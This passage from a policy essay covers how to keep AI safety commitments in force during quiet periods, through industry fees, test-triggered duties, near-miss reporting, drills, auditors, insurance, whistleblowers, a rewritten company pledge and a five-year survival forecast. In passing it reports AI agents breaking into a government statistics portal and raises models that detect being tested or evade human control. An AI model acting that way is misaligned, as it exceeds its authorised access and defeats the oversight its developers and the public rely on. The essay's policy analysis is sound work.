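*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it doesn't stop California or New York from giving their own AI regulators fixed terms and protection from dismissal.

### Fees from the companies

A regulator funded by taxes competes for money every year with schools, defence and other public services. If the industry funds it instead, cutting its budget saves taxpayers very little. For example, when fees cover 90% of the budget, a $2 million cut saves taxpayers only $200,000.

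The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recovered most of its budget from fees since the early 1990s. Congress still sets the total each year, so fees don't make the commission independent. Fees also depend on the size of the industry. As reactors closed in the 2010s, the remaining operators owed a larger share of the bill, and in 2018 Congress capped the yearly fee for each reactor. An AI regulator would be more vulnerable to a shrinking industry because there are so few frontier developers, and one merger could remove a fifth of the payers.

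Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. The money let the agency hire hundreds of reviewers, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one. Congress has renewed the fees six times. The law also protects public funding by letting the FDA collect and spend the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level.

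The companies support these fees because they get faster decisions in return, and this exchange also creates the dependence. Before every renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that medicines approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. For the first ten years, the agency also couldn't spend the fees on monitoring medicines after approval, which mattered to patients but didn't speed up sales.

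Fees are a good way to fund government testing bodies and the offices that enforce state AI laws. A levy on AI investment would keep pace with their workload better than a flat registration fee. A 0.01% levy on $500 billion in yearly investment, for example, would raise $50 million. The law should set the rate and require a minimum public contribution, and the companies that pay shouldn't negotiate the tests.

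### Duties that start with a test result

Many safety rules become stricter after an accident and looser when nothing happens. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, by law professor McDonnell (2013), argues that financial rules should do the opposite, tightening during booms, when banks take on more risk, and loosening after a crash, when the economy needs loans. But politicians and regulators share the optimism of a boom because people give too much weight to recent events. The paper's possible remedies include automatic triggers, which tighten a rule when a measurement passes a set level.

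For AI, the measurement would be what a model can do. A developer might have to add stronger security once a model could carry out a long cyberattack unaided, whether or not anyone had used one that way. The duty would then become stricter even in quiet years if models kept improving.

Bank regulators have tried both discretionary and automatic triggers. Since 2016 the Federal Reserve has been able to make large banks hold extra capital during a boom, but it left that requirement at zero through the long expansion that ended in 2020. The Bank of England, by contrast, raised its equivalent requirement twice in 2017. A trigger that depends on an official's decision may therefore go unused in good times.

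A 1991 American law leaves regulators less choice by requiring them to restrict a bank as its capital falls below fixed levels. Congress's auditors concluded in 2011 that the law had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because capital falls only after a bank is in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank still met its capital requirements when it failed.

AI tests could miss danger in the same way, especially if a model detects that it is being tested. A good trigger therefore needs a backup, such as a large increase in training computation or a fixed date for repeating the tests. It should also specify what happens after an unclear result, because Anthropic cited unclear results when it dropped its promise to pause. Such triggers suit company frameworks, which already use if-then rules, and laws whose computing thresholds will soon be out of date.

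### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, is meant to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes the lessons for others. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

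Collecting reports doesn't ensure that anyone will act on them. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, the NTSB counted more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. The FAA had the data but had left the helicopter route in place.

AI companies still largely control what outsiders learn about their near misses. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, that the company discovered this in August, and that it told the government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox.

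A confidential reporting system would need some changes for AI. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity. A legal limit on using reports to impose fines would protect companies more reliably than anonymity. Companies should still have to report serious incidents publicly, because otherwise they could use the confidential system to hide them. A body without enforcement powers should run the system, given how the telecoms companies reacted to the CSRB's link with CISA. The reports would also give a government testing body steady work during quiet periods and new evidence that the danger remained.

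### Drills and published tests

Drills let people learn from failures without a disaster. In the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used mock attacks to test the guards at American nuclear plants and found serious weaknesses at nearly half of those tested. No terrorist had attacked any of these plants, so the lack of attacks was not evidence of how well the guards would perform.

The commission cancelled the programme in 1998 to save money, then restored it after one of its security specialists objected and newspapers covered the dispute. In 2005 Congress required such exercises at least every three years. Drills are easy to cut in a quiet period, so the law or contract should set a minimum frequency.

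Drills can also become too easy. In 2004 critics pointed out that the company supplying the mock attackers also guarded about half the nuclear plants. Bank stress tests can leave out the danger that matters, as the Federal Reserve's did in 2022.

An AI company could run two useful drills. In one, an outsider gives an unannounced order to halt a training run and times the response. In the other, the outsider gives the company's testers a model with a hidden dangerous ability and records whether they find it. Publishing the pass or fail results would show customers and legislators what they are paying for, and the technical details could stay secret. These drills suit safety teams and public testing bodies because their work is otherwise hard to see.

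### Groups that would lose if the rules ended

Patashnik, a political scientist, argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that even admired reforms can quietly unravel, and that the ones that last change the politics around them. They create groups with a reason to defend the new rules and weaken the institutions that supported the old ones.

Airline deregulation is his clearest example of success. From 1978 the United States let airlines set their own fares and choose their routes, and Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected established airlines from competition. Kelman (2008) writes in *How to sustain reforms* that some of the old carriers then went bankrupt, while new ones appeared and invested in routes that made sense only under the new system. By then, going back would have been expensive for many companies.

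The tax reform of 1986 had no such protection. It removed many special tax breaks, but Patashnik and Zelizer explain in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that it left the rules for passing tax bills unchanged. Lobbyists went back to seeking tax breaks, and the tax code filled up with them again.

AI safety rules start at a disadvantage on this account. Patashnik told Grossmann in a Niskanen Center interview that a policy is likely to have trouble lasting if its benefits are spread thinly and its short-term costs fall heavily on a few groups. Safer AI benefits the whole public a little, while a handful of rich companies pay for it. Patashnik and Zelizer add that when a law originates in a crisis, opponents can more easily say later that the need has passed. Drafters can partly avoid this by defining the law's purpose by what models can do, without mentioning the incident that prompted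 it.

In the same interview, Patashnik suggested setting short expiry dates only for programmes that will quickly gain strong supporters, and letting the others run for at least a decade if possible. By that standard, the three-year limit in the June 2026 federal draft was too short, since audits would hardly have had time to create a profession that depended on them. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that analysts should check for such problems before a law passes.

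Auditors are the most obvious group to recruit. Illinois will require yearly audits, and the auditors paid to do them will have a reason to defend the requirement. But their influence is limited. In accounting, the audit firms' association failed to stop the exemption that Congress gave small companies in 2010. Auditors may also protect their clients. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. An AI auditor should therefore do no other work for the developer, and someone other than the developer's management should choose the auditor.

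Companies that have already paid to comply can be stronger allies. American power companies spent more than $18 billion on equipment to meet mercury limits the government set in 2012. When the first Trump administration reconsidered the rule, the industry asked it to keep the limits. In 2020 the administration withdrew the legal finding that justified the limits but left them in force.

This worked because nobody could get the money back. But companies can redirect most AI safety spending, for example by moving a safety researcher to product work within a week. Requirements for secure data centres or monitoring built into the training system would create more lasting support than requirements for staff. The drawback is that large companies may also defend rules that mainly keep out smaller competitors.

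### Liability, insurance and whistleblowers

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue the company that caused it, so it needs no agency or yearly budget. It suits harms that are common enough for courts and insurers to learn from. In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists faced high malpractice costs. They studied past claims and adopted standards for monitoring patients' breathing and oxygen. Twenty years later, their premiums, adjusted for inflation, were lower than before the change.

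There is no such record of claims for catastrophes, and a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million. It would have too little reason to spend on prevention even if courts worked perfectly.

Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, and an insurer can demand tests before it offers cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers wanted permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. But insurers can also relax when losses fall. After heavy losses from ransomware in 2020 and 2021, cyber insurers raised their prices and demanded better security. Prices then fell from 2023 as losses eased and insurers competed for customers. A law that requires insurance should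 therefore set minimum safety conditions, so that insurers can't drop them to win customers during a quiet spell.

Whistleblower protection is cheaper and addresses a different weakness. When a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong, its staff may be the only people who know. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion since 2011 to people who reported financial wrongdoing. The awards come from penalties rather than yearly appropriations, and they range from 10% to 30% of the money the government collects.

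Whistleblower protection usually fails because employers find another reason to dismiss the person or because the law doesn't cover what the person reported. Breaking a voluntary promise is often legal, so an employee who reveals it may have no protection. California's SB 53 closes some of this gap by making it a violation for a company to break its published framework. Whistleblower rules therefore help support any company promise, as long as the promise is also in a document with legal force.

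### Reviews that leave the rule in force

A law can require the kind of review that Romano wants and still stay in force if nobody acts. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits for common air pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The old limit applies until the agency changes it.

These reviews have moved limits in both directions. In 1979 the agency loosened its smog limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, and it has tightened the limit several times since.

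Reviews usually fail because nobody carries them out. The agency set a limit for lead in the air in 1978 and left it unchanged for 30 years, while scientists found that much smaller amounts harmed children. An environmental group sued over the missed reviews, a court set a deadline, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit by 90%. An AI law should likewise let outsiders go to court if a review is late. It could also assign someone to argue against the prevailing mood, a role McDonnell discusses under the name "regulatory contrarians". That person would present the evidence of danger during quiet periods and look for rules that did no good after an alarm.

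This arrangement suits laws and company frameworks better than an expiry date does, because an unrelated dispute can't end the rule by accident.

### Do lasting rules lock in mistakes?

A rule designed to last is hard to remove even when it is wrong. Legislators in 2027 know little about the models of 2031, and whoever wins later elections will have as much right to decide as they do. Rules can also last for bad reasons. The Civil Aeronautics Board survived for more than 40 years, partly because the airlines it protected from competition defended it. Auditors could defend a useless AI audit requirement in the same way.

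How much this matters depends partly on whether overregulation or deregulation is the more common mistake. McDonnell divides scholars of financial rules into those who mainly fear overregulation after a crisis, those who mainly fear deregulation in a boom, and those who think governments make both mistakes. McDonnell takes the last view and judges that American financial regulation has been at roughly the right level over the long run but poorly timed. There is too little history to tell which mistake is more common for AI.

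Under all of the arrangements above, a later legislature can still repeal a law by an ordinary vote, but it has to do so openly. The arrangements make it harder to end a commitment by neglect, such as by leaving seats empty, skipping a review or failing to renew a budget. A clause that required two-thirds of legislators to agree to a repeal would stop a simple majority from repealing the law, and the objection would be a good reason to reject it.

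Drafters can also reduce the harm from mistakes by protecting the duty and leaving the method open to change. A duty to test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons could be useful for decades, while any particular test may be obsolete within a year. Officials should also be able to lower a size threshold if they publish supporting evidence, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. Mistakes will still do some harm because groups with a stake in a rule will dispute the evidence against it, so drafters should protect only duties that seem likely to stay useful.

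### Rewriting one pledge

Suppose a company promises, "We will test our models for dangerous capabilities before we release them." It could keep this promise for ten years while cutting the tests to a single afternoon. The version below closes the main loopholes. Its numbers are judgement calls, kept fairly modest so that the pledge stays affordable.

1. *We will test every model that outperforms our last tested model on a published set of tasks, or that took twice as much computation to train. We will do this before staff use the model for other work, and again before release.* The original promise covered only released models, but an unreleased one did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

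2. *We will test for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, for cyberattacks, for automating AI research, and for evading human control.* A written list makes it obvious if the company drops a danger, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have.

3. *Outside testers will have the final version for at least 20 working days. Each year we will use at least 1% as much computing power for safety testing as for training.* A percentage of each year's total grows with the company, unlike OpenAI's fixed promise to its Superalignment team.

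4. *If a test finds one of these dangers or can't rule it out, we will apply the safeguard listed beside that danger before release.* The company can't treat an unclear result as a pass, but it can pay for a better test. The clause makes release depend on a safeguard and doesn't promise to pause all training whatever rivals do, since promises of that kind have the worst record.

5. *The head of safety can delay any release for up to 30 days. Only the board can overrule this, and we will publish its vote within a week.* A reorganisation can't quietly remove the authority to delay, because the clause names who has it.

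6. *The board's independent members will hire an outside auditor for three years and pay in advance. Every year the auditor will publish whether we kept each clause, and whether our testers found a dangerous ability that it had hidden in a model.* Management can't cancel the contract after a bad result or a quiet year. The auditor may do no other work for the company.

7. *Staff may report a broken clause or a near miss to the auditor or the government. We will not punish them for it or use a confidentiality agreement to stop them.* This covers breaches that outsiders could never see.

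8. *This pledge has no end date, and we will review it every two years. To weaken a clause, we must publish test results that justify the change, name the models it covers, and wait 180 days. Neither a rival's behaviour nor a lack of accidents is enough.* The company can still learn that a precaution is unnecessary, and it can strengthen a clause at any time. If it trains a more capable model, the old clause applies again until that model passes the same tests.

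9. *This pledge is part of the safety framework that California law requires us to publish, and of our contracts with government agencies and our insurer.* The California attorney general could then seek penalties for a broken clause. If Congress displaced California's law, the contracts would still apply. The company could still abandon the pledge by changing its framework and letting the contracts run out, but it would have to publish its reasons and find customers and an insurer willing to accept less.

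## Combining the evidence into a five-year forecast and updating it

A better-drafted pledge should last longer, but how much longer depends on everything else that could end it. One formula combines those risks. It gives the chance that a commitment in force on 1 January 2027 will still be in force on 31 December 2031, provided that no major incident happens in between:

S = (1 − h<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − h<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − h<sub>3</sub>) × (1 − h<sub>4</sub>) × (1 − h<sub>5</sub>) × r

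Here h<sub>1</sub> is the hazard rate in 2027, h<sub>2</sub> the rate in 2028, and so on, and r is the chance of renewal at an expiry date. The formula includes one r for each expiry date in the period. For example, with a 4% hazard every year and one renewal with a 70% chance, the chance of survival is 0.96<sup>5</sup> × 0.7, or about 57%.

Forecasting survival in effect requires separate rates. The formula also treats every failure as permanent, so it slightly underestimates the odds for budgets, which a later Congress can restore.

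### A company's pledge

The record of company frameworks suggests a 1% to 4% yearly risk that a developer stops publishing one. The risk that it drops a test or safeguard for a danger on its original list is 10% to 25%. I chose 2% and 17% as middle values by judgement.

One company's framework then has a 90% chance of surviving in form (0.98<sup>5</sup>) and a 39% chance of surviving in effect (0.83<sup>5</sup>).

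The model question is whether at least three of five companies will pass. If the companies decided independently, the chance would be about 31%. If they always made the same decision, it would be 39%, the same as for a single company. They copy one another a good deal but not completely, so 35% is a reasonable forecast. Uncertainty about the yearly rate matters far more than how much they copy one another, and it justifies a range of roughly 15% to 60%.

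### A public testing budget

CAISI's chance of survival depends partly on who controls the government. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) and President Trump remains in office until January 2029, so government will be divided for those two years. In Lewis's data, the risk of closure was about half as high under divided government.

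The estimated yearly risk of closure without a successor was 3% to 6%, so 3% is a fair rate for 2027 and 2028. From 2029 the rate could stay at 3% if government is still divided or rise to 6% if one party controls everything. The five-year chance of surviving in form is 86% in the first case and 78% in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 82%.

For survival in effect, the risk of breaking either spending limit was 8% to 18% a year. I use 12%, slightly below the middle, because CAISI has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. At 12% a year, the chance of staying within both limits for five years is 53%.

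The starting level for 2027 is still unknown. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026 and that the amounts for fiscal year 2027 are unsettled. The model question compares 2031 with 2027, so a generous first year would make the first limit harder to meet. If CAISI spends $10 million in 2027, $20 million in 2031 would meet it easily. If CAISI spends $100 million in 2027, the amount Obernolte proposed to the committee before withdrawing his amendment, it would need about $84 million in 2031 at 3% inflation. A forecaster should therefore also record the 2026 figure, which was at most $10 million.

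### A statutory duty

California's framework duty has no expiry date. It could end if the state repeals it (a 1% to 3% chance each year) or if Congress overrides it without enacting an equivalent (2% to 5% each year). At the midpoints, 2% and 3.5%, its chance of surviving in form for five years is (0.98 × 0.965)<sup>5</sup>, or 76%.

*How long do policy changes matter*, a forum post about research on state referendums, estimates a half-life of about 50 years for policies decided by referendum, or about 1.4% a year. My 2% repeal rate is a little higher, and it probably should be, because the post finds that the risk is greater in a policy's first few decades, and legislators may hesitate to undo something that voters approved directly. This comparison doesn't cover displacement by Congress.

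Survival in effect also requires some public enforcement, and the state must publish its incident reports for 2030 and 2031. If the yearly chance of a first case, settlement or confirmed investigation is 15%, the chance of at least one in five years is 56%. I put the chance that the state publishes both reports at 90%. Multiplying these by the earlier 0.76 gives 0.76 × 0.56 × 0.9, or 38%.

To see the effect of an expiry date, suppose a federal framework duty with the June draft's three-year limit were already in force on 1 January 2027. It would need one renewal before the end of 2031, and the estimated chance of renewal was 65% to 80%. With a 70% chance of renewal and a 4% yearly hazard, which is close to Lewis's average for federal agencies, the duty has a 57% chance of remaining law through 2031, as in the example above. If the chance of enforcement is the same as California's, the duty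 has a 32% chance of surviving in effect.

| Commitment | Survival in form | Range | Survival in effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's framework | 90% | 82–95% | 39% | 24–59% |
| At least three of five frameworks | 95% | 90–99% | 35% | 15–60% |
| CAISI | 82% | 73–86% | 53% | 37–66% |
| California's framework duty | 76% | 66–86% | 38% | 23–55% |
| Federal duty with a three-year limit (hypothetical) | 57% | 50–69% | 32% | 21–46% |

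The ranges come from using the more optimistic or more pessimistic rates throughout. They don't cover the possibility that the rates are based on the wrong kind of case.

### Which change would help most

The same formula shows what each improvement would be worth.

| Change | Survival in form | Survival in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the federal duty's expiry date | 57% → 82% | 32% → 45% |
| Redesign one company's pledge so that its yearly risks halve | 90% → 95% | 39% → 64% |
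| Give CAISI a basis in law | 82% → 91% | 53% → 59% |
| Guarantee that California's law stays in force | 76% → 100% | 38% → 50% |
| Double California's yearly chance of enforcement | No change | 38% → 57% |

Removing the expiry date greatly improves a commitment's odds of surviving in form. It improves the odds of survival in effect less, because a permanent duty can still go unenforced. For California, doubling the chance of enforcement would be worth more than a permanent guarantee against repeal.

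The redesigned pledge has the largest gain in effect, but that number depends on my assumption that its yearly risks would halve. The best support for the assumption comes from government. Bodies with a basis in law had about half the risk of closure in Lewis's data and lasted longer in the New Deal study by Boin and colleagues, which offers a fairly clean comparison because the same president and party founded all the bodies in one economic crisis. Neither study looked at companies. The redesign would gain more than removing the expiry date only if it cut the yearly risk by more than about three-tenths, from 17% to below 12%.

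The number of expiry dates also matters. A duty that needed two renewals in five years, each with a 70% chance of passing, would have only a 49% chance of surviving in form.

A federal duty may also have weaker defenders than its bipartisan sponsorship suggests. Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies* explains that repeals often fail because the party that passed a law treats it as part of its brand and resists repeal. Neither party would see a law like the FRONTIER Act as part of its brand, which makes the law a less attractive target but could also leave nobody in Congress with a strong reason to defend its budget.

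### How much of the erosion quiet would cause

Suppose a pledge has a 39% chance of surviving five quiet years. Competition, elections and costs would weaken it even without the quiet, so they account for part of the 61% chance that it fails. To separate their effect from that of quiet, a forecaster has to make the same forecast for a world in which a major incident does happen.

Suppose an incident happens at the start of 2029. Studies of focusing events show that responses vary a lot, so the size of the effect is a judgement. I assume the incident halves the risk of failure in 2029 and doubles the yearly chance of enforcement in California. Both effects then fade with the 4.1-year half-life estimated from flood insurance. For a company's pledge, the yearly risk is 17% in 2027 and 2028, 8.5% in 2029, 9.8% in 2030 and 10.9% in 2031.

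| Survival in effect | Five quiet years | Major incident at the start of 2029 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's framework | 39% | 51% | 12 points |
| CAISI | 53% | 63% | 10 points |
| California's framework duty | 38% | 53% | 15 points |

On these assumptions, quiet accounts for about a fifth of the pledge's risk of failure (12 of 61 points), so if the pledge weakens in 2030, complacency probably won't be the cause.

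The effect of an incident could be smaller than this. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress was still far from agreeing on any guardrails, and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). When the White House acted two weeks later, it asked the companies to police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The attack was a near miss, though, and a disaster that killed dozens of people might have moved Congress faster.

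An incident can also formally end a commitment, even if a successor continues it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress merged all or part of 22 agencies into the new Department of Homeland Security. A disaster caused by AI could likewise lead Congress to replace CAISI with a larger body, so the successor rule matters in this comparison.

### Counting one cause twice

The easiest mistake is to multiply two rates that include the same event. If CAISI closed, it would also break its spending limits, so the 12% rate already covers closure. Multiplying the 82% chance of staying open by the 53% chance of keeping its money counts closure twice and gives 43%, ten points too low.

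Elections cause the same problem. The 3% to 6% range for closure already allows for a new president in 2029. A forecaster who moved to 6% because of the election and then added Lewis's 67% increase for an unfriendly president would end up with a 10% rate. CAISI's chance of surviving would fall from 78% to 69% without any new evidence.

It isn't clear which president would be unfriendly to CAISI. The Trump administration inherited it from the Biden administration, but Axios reports that CAISI has since renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. Either party could now see CAISI as its own project or as the other party's.

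### When one election moves everything

Multiplying the survival chances of several commitments means treating their outcomes as independent. Suppose a company pledge, a testing budget and a statutory duty each have a 50% chance of surviving. If they are independent, the chance that all three survive is 12.5%, and so is the chance that all three fail.

Now suppose that each commitment's survival depends heavily on the 2028 election. Each has a 75% chance of surviving if one side wins and a 25% chance if the other does, and the two sides are equally likely to win. Each commitment still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three survive is now 22%, as is the chance that all three fail. Anyone who treats the commitments as independent backups for one another would badly underestimate the chance of losing them all.

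Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) linked repeals of major laws to a party's return to power after a long time in the minority. Neither the Democrats' return in 2027 nor a Republican return in 2029 would fit that pattern. The Democrats lost the House only in January 2023 and the Senate in January 2025. This lowers the risk of outright repeal after either election, but not necessarily the risk to budgets, which need a new decision every year.

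### Borrowing rates from the wrong place

The choice of reference class can change a forecast more than any of these corrections. At Lewis's average rate of 3.8% a year for federal agencies, a company's pledge would have an 82% chance of lasting five years. Based on the companies' own record, the chance is 39%. Federal agencies usually have legislators and budget committees supporting them, while a chief executive can quickly rewrite a pledge.

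Lewis's findings apply only loosely, even to CAISI. Lewis counted departments, bureaus and large offices but left out research institutions and offices too small for the government's official manual, so a centre with dozens of staff inside a larger institute might not have qualified. Small offices are probably easier to close, although Lewis found no clear evidence that having a separate line in the budget protected an agency.

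It is safer to run the forecast with at least two reference classes and publish both answers. For CAISI, the New Deal bodies' loss rate of 7% a year gives a 70% chance of surviving in form over five years, and the 1% rate for federal programmes gives 95%. My forecast of 82% is between them. If two plausible classes give answers 25 points apart, a forecast to the nearest percentage point is more precise than the evidence supports.

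### Updating the forecast every year

Some of the updating reflects only the passage of time. If a company's pledge is intact at the end of 2027, it has only four years left to survive, so its chance rises from 39% to 47% (0.83<sup>4</sup>). This rise isn't evidence that the pledge was stronger than expected. A forecaster should change the yearly rate itself only after seeing something more likely for a durable commitment than for a weak one.

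The forecast for the five-company question depends mostly on how many frameworks have already failed. If all five are intact at the end of 2027, the chance that at least three will pass in 2031 is about 45%. If one has failed, the chance is 28%, and if two have failed, it is 11%. These figures assume that the companies decide independently. If two companies drop the same safeguard within a few months, the forecast should be below 11%, because the others may soon copy them.

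Most of the information needed is public. The main source for spending is the Commerce Department's budget documents. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* and its yearly successors give an earlier sign of how much money the Senate wants the department to have. The limits for CAISI in the table are the yearly falls that would break the model question's limits if they continued for four years. The new estimates for CAISI's spending and for a missed audit deadline are judgements, and the others follow from the formula.

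| Indicator | Source | How far to move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers, tests and safeguards in the five frameworks | Saved copies, compared every January; the reasons companies publish under SB 53 | Chance that three of five pass, after 2027: 45% with no failures, 28% with one, 11% with two |
| Outside auditors under the White House Accord | Company announcements after 31 December 2026 | All six hired: no change. A missed deadline: lower that company's chance from 39% to about 30% |
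| CAISI's spending after inflation | Commerce Department budget documents; companies' transparency reports for the number of models | A yearly fall of more than 7% in total or 16% per model: lower survival in effect to about 35%. Neither: raise it to about 60% |
| A law establishing CAISI | Congress's public record of bills | Raise survival in form from 82% to 91% |
| Public enforcement of SB 53 | The attorney general's announcements and court records | A first case in 2027: raise survival in effect from 38% to 72%. None by the end of 2028: lower it to 29% |
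| A federal law that replaces the state duties | The text of the law | If passed in 2027, survival in form is about 59% with a three-year limit and 85% with equivalent duties and no limit |
| Control of the White House and Congress in January 2029 | Election results | CAISI's chance of surviving the last three years in form: 91% if divided, 83% if one party controls both |

The forecast should change much more if a company misses the auditor deadline than if every company meets it. Stan reports that all six companies agreed to the date less than a month in advance, so hiring an auditor on time is the least we should expect. A company that missed the deadline while the public was still worried about AI would be unlikely to keep a more expensive promise in 2030.

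Several indicators can also move for the same reason. If a new administration cuts CAISI's budget and backs a law to override California's, the forecaster should lower both estimates once and not lower them again when the president's party issues its next statement against AI regulation.
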